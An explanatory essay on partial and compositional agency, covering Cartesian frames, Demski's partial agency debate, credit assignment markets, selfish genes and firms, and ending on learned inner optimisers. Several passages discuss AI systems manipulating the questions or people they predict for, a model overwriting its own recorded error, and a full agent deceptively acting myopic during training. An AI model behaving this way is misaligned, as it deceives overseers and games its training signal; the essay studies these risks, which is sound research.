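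The boundary around a learning program may take in a whole neural network or only its last few layers, with the earlier ones counted as part of the environment, and the best policy can depend on which boundary is chosen. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having that goal, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Whether a system adapts is also open to interpretation. A thermostat can be said to adapt because its output changes when the room cools, or not to adapt because it follows the same rule all year.

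Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, which will label price as the utility if an investigator leaves the manager's bonus out of the model. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether behaviour can in principle separate agents from non-agents, since there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame. They leave open how to choose a frame, and they don't show that every frame is equally good for a given purpose. For example, someone who wants to know what will happen tonight if the heater starts to cool should leave the engineers outside the boundary, because no engineer will come before morning. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument is purely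 philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a formal treatment of one part of this, the boundary between an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome for each pair. It amounts to a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. In the supplier example, the frame for the purchasing department might look like this, with the cost to the firm in each cell:

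| | Spare parts, rival on time | Spare parts, rival late | No spare parts, rival on time | No spare parts, rival late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from regular supplier | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Buy from rival | $90 | $90 | $90 | $390 |

The department chooses between two suppliers, and the warehouse's stock is part of its environment. The firm controls both the supplier and the stock, so its frame has four rows, one for each combination, and only two columns, for whether the rival delivers on time. The outcomes are the same in both tables, but the stock counts as a choice in the firm's.

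Garrabrant and colleagues use such frames to define when one agent is a sub-agent of another. In a company, a personal assistant might be a sub-agent of the sales department and of the company, but not of the finance department. They also treat an agent that has made a commitment as a sub-agent of its earlier self, because the commitment leaves it fewer options. If the purchasing department signs a one-year contract with the regular supplier, the department after signing is a sub-agent of the department before signing, even though both want the same low prices.

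Sub-agency in this sense is therefore about options, and a sub-agent need not have a narrower objective, or any objective. Garrabrant and colleagues treat whether the sub-agents' values match those of the larger agent as a separate question. They also don't single out one set of parts as the real ones. A company's sub-agents are its departments at one level of description, and individual employees, such as the assistant and the chief executive, at another.

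### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha adds a condition on what happens inside the boundary. He holds that biologists may treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits contribute to a single overall goal instead of working against each other. Most organisms largely meet this condition, because eyes, legs and stomach all help the animal survive and reproduce. But some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs while making it less fertile. To the extent that such genes shape the animal, it has no single goal.

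The value estimator has unity of purpose by construction if training adjusts all its internal numbers to reduce the same error. A department may lack this unity, for example if one buyer looks for low prices and another favours suppliers who offer good lunches. In that case, "the department wants low prices" describes only some of its orders.

The requirement applies to the whole as well. A purchasing department that saves $10 on a part at the risk of a $300 delay is working against the factory floor. Stronger evidence that the department has its own objective weakens the case for treating the firm as an agent with one goal. The conflict varies in degree and disappears when the department's objective ranks its options in the same order as the firm's, as it does under weak separability.

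The causal criterion can also make the opposite mistake and merge agents that share an objective. Kenton and colleagues tested their procedure on a model in which a human and a robot have the same utility, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The procedure treated the two as one agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it by taking into account what each party knows. Similarly, if a firm paid every department only a share of total profit, the procedure would identify the firm as a single agent and miss the departments, because it can distinguish a part from the whole only when their objectives differ.

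### Agents inside a mind

Some philosophers have used agent-like parts to explain the mind. An old objection to theories of vision is that they put a little person, or homunculus, inside the head to look at the image from the eyes, and then have to explain how the little person sees. Homuncular functionalism, which Dennett and William Lycan defended, accepts homunculi as long as each is simpler than the whole. Seeing a face might require one part that finds edges, another that groups them into shapes and a third that compares the shapes with remembered faces. Each of these consists of still simpler parts, and so on down to parts that do no more than a switch could.

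In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that only a whole human being or animal can meaningfully be said to believe, decide or see. They called applying these words to a brain or a part of one a "mereological fallacy", a confusion of part and whole. People can tell that someone has decided to leave by what she says and does. In Bennett and Hacker's view, nothing the left half of her brain does would count as deciding to leave, so saying that it has decided explains nothing.

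Dennett replied that the parts have something weaker than full beliefs and desires, and that ascribing these weaker states to them is justified if it helps explain how the whole works. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, which suggests what weaker forms could look like. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic kind of agency, since it responds in one of a fixed set of ways. The thermostat has slightly more. A value estimator in training is strong on expectation and learning but makes no plans. The department has all seven capacities, though head office limits its autonomy.

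The objection is therefore weaker against the formal criteria than against the language people use to describe their results. An experiment can check the claim that the critic's estimates change so as to reduce the squared error, and that claim attributes no beliefs to the critic. The further claim that the critic wants to be accurate, and would therefore resist being switched off, relies on what people know about whole agents with wants, and none of the experiments on the critic supports it.

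The department differs because its parts are people, who do have beliefs and wants. The doubt is whether the department as a whole is also an agent. Chai and Railton see no difficulty in principle with an organised group of agents being capable of agency itself.

*Notes on Compositional Agency*, an informal, unsigned set of notes, reports that the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a criterion stricter than any of these, under which a part counts as a sub-agent only if it is aware of its situation and responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A department that presents its savings to head office just before the annual budget would qualify, but a thermostat would not, nor would a critic that only reduces its error.

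### One behaviour, several objectives

Even when a part of a system is clearly an agent, its behaviour may not reveal its objective. Suppose the warehouse has been full of stock for years and the purchasing department has always bought from the cheapest supplier. The department may be trying to minimise only the price, or it may be trying to minimise the firm's total costs, since late deliveries do no harm while the warehouse is full. Or the manager may be trying to earn a bonus that depends on price. All three objectives lead to the same orders.

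MacDermott and colleagues found that a narrower objective can fit an agent's behaviour even better than its true one. They computed the best behaviour for an agent on a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff to avoid and a goal region of one to four squares. With four goal squares, the agent still headed for the nearest ones. Its score for the reward it was actually maximising was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. But when the researchers searched for the reward function that best explained the behaviour with four squares, the score was 35.4. They attribute this to a narrower goal that counts only the nearest squares. Fewer ways of behaving do well on the narrower goal, so success at it is stronger evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

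A theorem in the same paper extends the problem to time. If a choice affects next week only through the state of things tomorrow, then an agent that is goal-directed towards next week is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow. This is because each possible state tomorrow has an expected value for next week, and those values define an objective about tomorrow. A department that orders parts today for next week's production will look like one that just wants a full warehouse. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether an agent has a short horizon or a long one.

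Experiments can separate some of these possibilities. If the warehouse is emptied and the department is told, it will go back to the regular supplier if it cares about total costs and stay with the rival if it cares about price. Cutting the link between prices and the bonus tests the manager's motive. To test how far ahead the department plans, head office could announce that the factory will close next week and see whether the orders for parts continue. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such tests might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the situations observed so far, but they leave this to future work.

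Such tests also have limits, because a department that stays with the rival after the warehouse is empty may care only about price, or may not have understood what an empty warehouse means for the factory. We can find out by looking at how it makes its decisions, for example whether its spreadsheet has a column for the cost of delays. MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside neural networks in a similar way could reveal which variables a system is pursuing, and that the answer would be more reliable in new situations than one based on behaviour. In 2024 they described such methods as still at an early stage, although researchers have since found signs of search inside some trained networks.

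## Why do learning and selection tend to produce narrow optimisers?

When an agent's behaviour fits several objectives, it helps to know what the process that produced it rewarded. Evolution, markets and machine learning all keep what scores well and drop what scores badly. This seems to favour agents that use every available channel to raise their scores. For example, a predictor that makes tomorrow's questions easier will score better over the two days than one that doesn't.

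Demski calls this puzzle the partial agency paradox. A designer can set up a process that rewards good answers and ignores every other way of raising the score. Such a process can't stop an agent from using those other ways, so some agent should eventually use them and outscore the rest, yet partial agency is common.

His answer in *Partial Agency* is that selection rewards partial agency by default, and nobody has to balance the incentives to make an agent indifferent to a channel. The argument has four steps:

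1. To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time.
2. This cuts its experience into episodes. The boundary is hard if the designer resets the environment, as between two games of chess. It is soft if the environment keeps returning to the same states however badly the system does, or if discounting makes the distant future count for very little.
3. The feedback on an episode strengthens or weakens whatever produced the system's behaviour in that episode.
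4. Behaviour that costs something in one episode and pays off in another therefore gets the blame for the cost but no special credit for the gain.

Step 3 describes how many standard algorithms work, and anyone can check it by reading them. Steps 1 and 2 are generalisations about learning, which Demski offered as "very rough intuitions".

Under this argument, a program can still learn to pursue rewards that come much later in the same episode. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions, and the training process tracks which actions came before which rewards. When each game is a separate episode, a chess program can therefore learn to give up a piece to win thirty moves later, but it isn't trained to lose one game to help it win another.

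### Free riders

Step 4 needs a further argument, because manipulation does eventually produce a gain, and some part of the system gets credit for it. Demski argues that most of this credit goes to the wrong part.

He describes a predictor as a collection of patterns that compete for influence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a pattern's influence as how responsible it is for what the AI does, and says that training selects a pattern when its influence grows. This growth is easy to calculate in a Bayesian predictor, which answers with a weighted average of many hypotheses' predictions. After each item, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. If a hypothesis scores 0.1 lower than a rival on one item under the logarithmic score from the bank example, its weight relative to the rival's is therefore multiplied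 by e^−0.1, or about 0.905.

Suppose the items come in pairs, and an odd answer to item 1 makes item 2 easier to predict. One hypothesis, the manipulator, gives the odd answer and loses 0.1 on item 1. Another, the free rider, gives its best answer to item 1 and loses nothing. Both then score 1 higher on item 2 than they would have without the odd answer.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
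| Manipulator | −0.1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Free rider | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If the manipulator and the free rider start with equal weights, the ratio of the manipulator's weight to the free rider's after n rounds is e^(−0.1n). After 50 rounds it is e^−5, or about 1 to 150. The manipulation may stop much sooner, because it works only while the manipulator has enough weight to change the predictor's answer. If that takes a quarter of the total weight, the manipulation stops after 11 rounds, when the ratio reaches 1 to 3. Item 2 is then as hard as it was at the start, so the free rider loses its gain and the predictor as a whole loses a gain of about 0.9 per round.

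If some hypothesis with a positive starting weight does as well as the manipulator on everything else but avoids the losses from manipulating, it follows mathematically that the manipulator's share of the weight shrinks towards zero for as long as it keeps taking those losses. Applying this result to real learners requires the further assumption that they contain such a hypothesis. Demski listed as an open question whether anyone could formalise his argument.

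Training a neural network usually adjusts one set of numbers instead of weighing many hypotheses. But a similar result holds for plain gradient descent, which nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score on the current item. Suppose one number affects only the answer to item 1, and a larger value lowers the score on that item by 0.1 but makes item 2 easier. When training reaches item 2, the item is already fixed and the number has no effect on the answer, so the nudge is zero. The only nudge comes from item 1, and it lowers the number.

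In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so the calculation is less conclusive. If the pattern that manipulates item 1 is also the one that exploits item 2, training on item 2 strengthens both habits. Demski thinks this situation is fragile, since any other pattern that can give the easy answer gets a share of the credit. He allows an important exception for an inner optimiser, a learned component that itself searches for outputs that score well. It might be the only part of the network that has the information needed to exploit what it has set up.

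A commenter, Ofer, thought evolutionary algorithms were a counterexample. These algorithms keep a population of models, copy the ones that score best and mutate the copies. Ofer argued that a model that made later items easier would be more likely to survive. Demski replied that the other models in the population face the same easier items, so they benefit just as much. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument.

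### Gains that rivals cannot share

The free-rider argument fails if only the manipulator can exploit the manipulation. Demski worked out such a case at the end of the *Partial Agency* series. Suppose a Bayesian predictor also writes a log that people read, and each hypothesis can add text to it. A hypothesis gains nothing over its rivals from a message that makes the world easier for all of them to predict, but it gains a lot from one that leads readers to do something its rivals don't expect.

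For example, suppose one hypothesis has 10% of the weight and writes a tip that leads readers to sell a certain share. It gives a 90% probability to a crash in the price, and every other hypothesis gives 1%. If the price does crash, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 91%.

The predictor as a whole gave the crash a probability of 9.9%, for a log score of −2.3. If nobody had written the tip and the price had stayed steady, a 99% prediction of "no crash" would have scored −0.01. The tip made the whole predictor far less accurate and gave most of the weight to the hypothesis that wrote it.

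Demski compares this with evolution, which favours genes that outcompete rival genes even when the species suffers. Some mice carry a gene on the Y chromosome that makes all of a male's offspring sons, who all inherit the gene. It spreads faster than its rivals while females become scarce, and in the extreme it can drive the population to extinction. Demski borrows the phrase "evolving to extinction" for the predictor, but calls it hyperbole because a predictor doesn't die out.

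The example depends on hypotheses being running code that can affect the world, whereas in textbook probability theory a hypothesis is only a statement. Even without a log, a hypothesis can gain in the same way through people's decisions if they act on the predictions.

In the free-rider case, selection removes the manipulator and leaves a predictor that just answers each question, which is the kind of narrowness people want. Here, selection spreads the manipulator instead. In both cases, Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another and does not use the accuracy of the predictor as a whole.

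### Independent data points

Shah explained partial agency differently. Learning algorithms usually treat data points as independent draws from one source, which assumes that no data point affects another. If a predictor learns from pairs of questions and answers, the algorithm can't represent how the first answer affects the second question. If a program learns from transcripts of single games, it can't represent an opponent who changes strategy between games.

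Demski at first thought this was right, then decided that independence was irrelevant because free riding happens without it. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data, with more weight on shorter programs. It can represent any computable effect of one item on another. But it adjusts weights by Bayes' rule, regardless of how much each hypothesis influenced the answer, so a free rider would still overtake a manipulator.

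Similarly, a weather forecaster uses yesterday's weather to predict today's, so she doesn't treat the days as independent, but she doesn't try to make tomorrow's weather easier to forecast.

Shah replied that independence was only an especially clean example. His broader claim was that any learner inside the world must miss something that his imagined process outside the universe would find. The two explanations still suggest different remedies for someone who wants a full agent. If independence were the whole problem, giving the learner hypotheses about how its answers affect later questions would be enough. If free riding is the problem, the learner must also credit those effects to whichever part produced them.

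### Simplicity and imitation

Hubinger objected that full agency may be simpler to represent than partial agency. If so, a learner that favours simple hypotheses would start out biased towards full agency. Suppose the free rider's program is 10 bits longer than the manipulator's. Under Solomonoff induction, the free rider starts with about 1/1,000 of the manipulator's weight. If manipulation adds 0.1 to the manipulator's loss each round, the free rider needs about 70 rounds to catch up. If it adds only 0.001, the free rider needs about 7,000.

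Demski agreed, but thought a theory of partial agency could describe behaviour in the limit and ignore how common manipulators are at the start. That is reasonable for a theory, but a real training run may end before it removes a manipulation that hurts performance only slightly.

Hubinger also pointed out that a full agent can imitate a myopic one, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive and behaves well only during training. Such an agent never incurs the 0.1, so its weight stays level with that of a truly myopic predictor, and more rounds of training don't help to tell them apart. Demski accepted this too.

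Free riding also offers no protection when the same item bears the cost and gets the gain, as in Wei Dai's example of a model that overwrites its own recorded error. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if a model did this, because he expects learned objectives to be simple and easy to read off the input, as pain is for an animal. An objective about one memory cell would require a detailed model of the computer, much as an animal would need a detailed model of biology to care about spreading its DNA.

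Wei Dai answered that the simpler objectives would score worse if the training data were varied enough, so with enough computing power, training might eventually find the objective about the memory cell. Another commenter pointed to errors in the stored answers. If 1% of them are wrong, a model whose objective is to match the stored answers could score better than one whose objective is to give true answers. All of this is conjecture about systems more capable than any that existed when they wrote in 2019.

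### The bucket brigade

Machine learning researchers faced the problem of free riders long before this debate. Demski's later post *The Credit Assignment Problem* discusses an example from the 1970s, when the computer scientist John Holland began work on programs made of many small rules, called classifiers. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which rules to reinforce when the whole program does well.

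Holland's solution was a market called the bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each rule has a condition, an action and a store of credit. The rules whose conditions match the current situation bid some of their credit, and the highest bidders act. They pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier. Any reward from outside goes to the rules active when it arrives, and new rules replace the ones that go bankrupt.

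Suppose three rules act in turn, and the last one earns a reward of 100.

| Rule | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 from B | 20 |
| B | 30 | 60 from C | 30 |
| C | 60 | 100 from outside | 40 |

Rule A never receives the reward, but it profits because B pays to follow it. Each rule's objective is narrow, since its wealth depends only on what it pays and what the next rule pays it. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) quotes Holland's claim that the scheme gives credit to "early-acting, stage-setting classifiers" if they make later rewards possible on average.

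But the scheme can also give credit to rules that contribute nothing. According to the same history, rules that act in the same step share the next payment equally. If a useless rule P bids 5 and acts alongside B, they each receive 30 of rule C's payment of 60. P makes a profit of 25, while B, which paid 30, only breaks even. With a second copy of P, each rule gets 20 and B loses 10 every time. Once B goes bankrupt, the chain that paid P breaks too.

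Demski calls such rules parasites and says the problem proved hard to solve. A rule could in principle identify which earlier rules had helped it and pay only those, but that is a difficult judgement for what is supposed to be a tiny fragment of a thought process.

Kwee and colleagues describe two attempts to repair the market. Holland's version could create credit out of nothing, which led to inflation, so Jürgen Schmidhuber designed systems in which total credit stayed constant apart from consumption and outside rewards. Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, also enforced property rights. One agent at a time owns the right to act and sells it to the highest bidder. P could no longer collect a share of C's payment just by acting alongside B. To profit, it would have to buy the right to act and resell it at a higher price without having improved anything.

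According to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Baum also observed that an agent's best bid equals the total reward expected if that agent acts now. There is a convergence proof for temporal-difference learning, a related method that corrects each estimate of future reward using the estimate made one step later. But that proof doesn't account for competition between agents, so it doesn't show that a market of rules will settle on the right bids.

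The market was hard to run in practice. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a Hayek machine and tested it on copying a stack of coloured blocks. When they installed five rules known to solve every version of the task, the machine built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. When it had to find the rules itself, it typically got stuck at a height of 5. They wrote that keeping such a machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

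*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea with language models. Its agents have narrow roles, such as planning or checking, and can write only short outputs. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy in the best run was 57.0%, compared with 15.9% before training. The same model working alone without these restrictions scored 51.9%. The average across runs was 43.9%, so a typical market did worse than the single model.

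### Selection and control

Some of Holland's successors stopped giving credit to single rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, selecting each set on its overall performance. This removes the advantage of free riding. In the predictor example, suppose each set of hypotheses gets its own sequence of items. A set that manipulates item 1 and exploits item 2 then scores 0.9 more per round than a set that does neither, so selection favours the sets that manipulate.

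Demski compares the two approaches to a firm that promotes its best employees and to customers who choose between firms. A purchasing department that gets a bonus for low prices may keep buying from an unreliable supplier for years. Customers see only the finished product, so if it is delayed, they may drive the whole firm out of business.

Comparing whole sets of rules fairly requires running each one separately. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes processes that can do this from those that can't. A selection process tries an option, measures how good it is and tries another. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, makes a single flight, and every turn changes which turns are still available.

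Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls one real game, but it chooses each move by searching through many imagined ones. A gambler at a row of slot machines can return to any machine, as in selection, but every pull costs real money, so Demski counts this as control. He was still "somewhat confused" about the distinction, and considered that it might be more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system.

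Even so, it removes much of the paradox. Mathematically, selection by global search can find whatever scores highest on a fixed measure, given enough time. Shah's process outside the universe selects over whole histories, so it produces a full agent. A learner inside the world has only one history, so it is limited to control.

Engineers can get closer to full agency by using a simulator. If they run each candidate through a thousand simulated years and keep the one with the highest total reward, they select for behaviour that uses every channel within the simulation. Demski agrees that a perfect simulation would allow full agency, but doesn't think it solves his problem, because real environments can't be reset. His claim that narrowness is the default is therefore strongest for systems that learn while they act.

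### The gradient gap

A system can learn to predict even from a single history, because each outcome shows which way to correct the forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, she knows that a higher number would have been better.

Actions are harder to correct than predictions. Suppose a shopkeeper raises the price of a coat to $120 and earns $500 that day. She doesn't know what she would have earned at $100. She also doesn't know whether the $500 came from the new price or from last week's advertising. Demski calls this difference between predicting and acting the "gradient gap".

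The usual way to close it is to predict an action's value first. If the shopkeeper had good reason to expect $450 at the old price, then $500 suggests the new price was an improvement. The actor and critic described earlier work this way.

An agent with broad aims may therefore need a part with a narrow one. If the critic were rewarded for favouring the actor instead of for accuracy, its estimates would become useless, much as parasites ruin the bucket brigade. Demski found this odd because full agency is supposed to mean pursuing one objective, yet here it depends on keeping two objectives apart. An agent that overrode the critic would damage the structure that made it effective.

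But a program doesn't always have to predict the value of actions to choose between them. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of every action that came before a reward, in proportion to the reward. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 3 and action B always gives 2, and a program starts by choosing each half the time. It reinforces both, but A more strongly. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, A's rises on average. A theorem shows that such updates, on average, point in the direction that increases expected reward.

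Demski thinks these methods make learning much noisier and probably rely on the system repeatedly returning to the same situations. In the comments on his post, he accepted that a version which gives less credit to older actions was a plausible counterexample to the gap. In many cases, then, a value prediction makes learning more efficient, but nobody has proved that it is necessary.

Evolution also learns behaviour directly, because the number of offspring measures how well each genome did. But it learns through births and deaths, so an animal can't use the same signal during its own life.

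### A conjecture about full agency

Three weeks after *Partial Agency*, Demski conjectured that no learning system will eventually learn to take every Pareto improvement. He based this on an analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a desired result. The field has many proofs that no set of rules can achieve everything one would like.

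*The Credit Assignment Problem* suggests how the conjecture might follow from two claims: that learning to act always requires a model that predicts something, and that models always bring some form of myopia. Policy-gradient methods cast doubt on the first claim. Demski supports the second mainly with examples. One is logical induction, which *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes as assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences by their prices in a prediction market. Logical induction restricts an agent's beliefs very little, but agents that use it still fail some decision problems. Demski said he didn't believe the whole argument with high probability.

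He also admitted that the conjecture was vague, since he had not defined what it means to learn to take every Pareto improvement. On one reading it is trivially false. Under the conditions given earlier, a strictly myopic agent never refuses a Pareto improvement, so a system that learned strict myopia would count as a full agent. The conjecture needs a definition that rules this out.

Demski's main reservation was that many systems have a reason to make themselves more consistent. If an agent expects its later choices to undo its earlier ones, it may change itself or commit to a plan. If agents tend to become full agents in this way, it shouldn't be so hard to find incentives that push a learner towards full agency. Demski claims only that training can favour partial agency while "the rules of the game remain intact". He gives humans as an example of a product of evolution intelligent enough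 to change them.

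## Do goal-directed parts arise inside larger optimising systems?

Evolution, markets and neural network training each select for one thing but can produce parts that work towards something else. Evolution produced humans, who have their own goals, and genes that spread by harming the animals that carry them. Markets produced firms with many departments, and training can turn a neural network into a planner. These processes differ in how far the two objectives can diverge before something realigns them.

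### Selfish genetic elements

Most genes spread by helping the organism that carries them to reproduce. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines the exceptions as stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same genome, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed. One example is the gene described earlier that makes a male mouse father only sons.

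Biologists nevertheless predict how animals forage, mate and care for their young by assuming that each animal behaves as if it were maximising its own reproductive success, and these predictions are often accurate. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) try to explain why selfish genes don't make such predictions fail.

They tested an idea that the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in 1971. A gene that distorts a trait of the organism for its own benefit harms nearly all the other genes, because they depend on the organism's reproduction. A mutation that silences the distorter can therefore spread if it arises in any of those genes. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small "cabal", made up of all the genes that would gain from the distortion, whether or not they cause it.

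Scott and West's model gives the distorter a strength k between 0 and 1. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half of its offspring. A parent with one copy of the distorter passes it to a share (1 + t)/2, but has fewer offspring by a fraction c. Both t and c increase with k. A rare distorter spreads if

c < t(1 − c)

which means that the offspring it gains through biased inheritance outnumber those it loses.

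In one of their examples, t = k and c = k/2. A distorter with k = 0.6 is then passed to 80% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50%, but each carrier has 30% fewer offspring. The number of copies grows by a factor of 0.7 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.12 per generation, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Every animal then has 30% fewer offspring, and the distorter loses its transmission advantage because no alternative versions of the gene remain.

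Now suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome silences the distorter, and animals with this suppressor lose 10% of their offspring instead of 30%. The suppressor then spreads. For any such suppressor to spread, suppression must eliminate fewer offspring than the distortion does. As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage in inheritance while its carriers still lose offspring to suppression, so the distorter disappears.

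A weak distorter can escape suppression. With k = 0.1, it reduces offspring by only 5%, so a suppressor that reduces them by 10% would do more harm than the distorter. But mutations also change the distorter, and in this example a stronger version always outcompetes a weaker one until k reaches 1. Suppression becomes beneficial once k passes 0.2. Selection on the distorter therefore tends to lead to its suppression, and never makes it serve the organism better.

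### How much distortion survives

Suppressors take time to appear, and meanwhile the distorter does its damage. Scott and West estimate the average over evolutionary time as follows. If the cabal makes up a fraction θ of the genome, new distorters arise at a rate proportional to θ, and suppressors at a rate proportional to 1 − θ. Distorters that are strong enough to provoke suppression are then active for a share of the time equal to the ratio of the two rates, so

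average distortion = k × θ/(1 − θ) × (mutation rate for distorters / mutation rate for suppressors).

The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors. In fruit flies, the Y chromosome has about 0.1% of the genes. If the two mutation rates are equal, a Y-chromosome distorter with k = 0.6 produces an average distortion of 0.0006. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome, which gives an average distortion of 0.025. If a cabal had half the genome, the average distortion would be the full 0.6.

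The formula assumes that gene frequencies settle faster than new distorters arrive. When the cabal is large, several distorters may be present at once, and the result depends on how they interact. If each distorter needs its own suppressor and the distorters don't interfere with each other, the organism is more distorted than the formula predicts. Scott and West found that real cabals are usually too small for this to matter.

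Their best evidence comes from fruit fly genes on the X chromosome that kill sperm carrying a Y, so that most offspring are daughters. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression of it. In two species, researchers introduced such a gene and saw suppression evolve. Crosses between species can produce offspring with a skewed sex ratio even when neither parent species shows one. This suggests that the parents carried both distorters and suppressors, which crossing separated.

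The model leaves out selfish genes that gain without distorting a trait. One is *Segregation Distorter*, a group of fruit-fly genes that kills sperm carrying the rival chromosome. Here too, other parts of the genome suppress the selfish genes. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 fly strains and found that widespread suppressors limit its spread, rather than loss of the DNA sequence it targets. But suppression does not always eliminate selfish elements. *Ancient gene drives* describes some that have stayed at stable frequencies in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

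None of these genes chooses anything. A distorter has one effect, and would keep having it even if that no longer helped the gene spread. By the causal criterion, it is like the finished thermostat, which counts as an agent only together with the process that built it. But selection adjusts the distorter's strength in response to its effects, so the gene and its evolutionary history together behave like an agent whose only objective is to make more copies of the gene.

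### Cancer

Cancer involves selection among cells within one body. When a mutation makes a cell divide when it shouldn't, more cells end up with that mutation, and further mutations can help the cell's descendants crowd out their neighbours. The cells need no foresight, because faster-growing lineages become more common without it.

Such a lineage must also solve problems that no single cell can. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that a tumour's cells must cooperate to grow blood vessels. The essay also stresses that defection is rare, since only a handful of the human body's trillions of cells start a cancer over a lifetime.

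Part of the explanation is that the body's cells have nearly the same genes and, apart from sperm and eggs, leave no descendants after the body dies. Evolution has therefore favoured genes that make cells control their growth. A tumour almost always dies with its host, so each new tumour starts from ordinary cells. A selfish gene passes to the next generation, and selection can refine it over thousands of generations, which makes it a more lasting threat to the organism than any one cancer.

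### Firms and bankruptcy

The economist Ronald Coase asked why, if competitive markets are so good at allocating resources, much of the economy consists of firms whose managers tell people what to do. A firm could, in principle, close its purchasing department and hire an outside buyer for each order. As Gwern summarises Coase's answer, the firm would then have to negotiate every contract, protect its trade secrets and guard against betrayal, which can cost more than the market saves.

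Gwern adds that a market compares proposals but does not come up with them. A company can put its cleaning out to tender, but the winning contractor still has to plan who cleans which floor and when, and is unlikely to do so by auctioning the shifts among the cleaners. Large firms now use software to solve planning problems with millions of variables.

A firm gets slow, crude feedback from the market. If it learned only whether it had gone bankrupt, it would get a single yes or no for billions of decisions about hiring, prices and premises, and couldn't tell which ones mattered. So it also measures things that change faster, such as daily sales or the price of parts, and rewards people for improving them. Gwern calls the fast measure an inner loss and survival in the market an outer loss. A firm can learn faster from the inner loss, but that loss may reward the wrong things and is easier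 to game than the outer one.

The purchasing department's narrow objective arises in this way. Price is known on the day of the order, but the harm from a late delivery may show up months later in another department's accounts. In the earlier example, buying from the rival cost the firm an expected $120 instead of $100. Head office could prevent this by checking every order, but that pays only if a check costs less than $20. The same condition applies to suppressor genes, and in both cases it leaves small distortions in place.

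Bankruptcy is the final check, but it removes whole firms. A wasteful department can survive for decades if the rest of the company earns enough, and a good department disappears when its company fails. Gwern also argues that firms, unlike genes, cannot copy themselves. A new division may have none of what made its parent successful, so selection removes the worst firms without steadily improving the rest. Bankruptcy is therefore a weak reason to expect departments' objectives to align with the firm's.

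Selection can do more when copying is exact. Gwern's example is a system DeepMind built in 2018 to play capture-the-flag, a team video game. Within each match, the programs learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. A program could score many points and still lose by neglecting its teammates, so a second, slower process compared a population of 30 programs by matches won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. The programs still pursued their narrow inner rewards, but this outer process adjusted how much each kind of event was worth until pursuing those rewards won matches.

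### Inner optimisers

DeepMind's engineers built both levels of that system on purpose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that a second level can also appear without anyone intending it. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

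Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. It judges them by the base objective, such as the total reward in a game. If the resulting network also searches, the criterion it uses is its inner objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. This is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good scores, and nobody writes it down.

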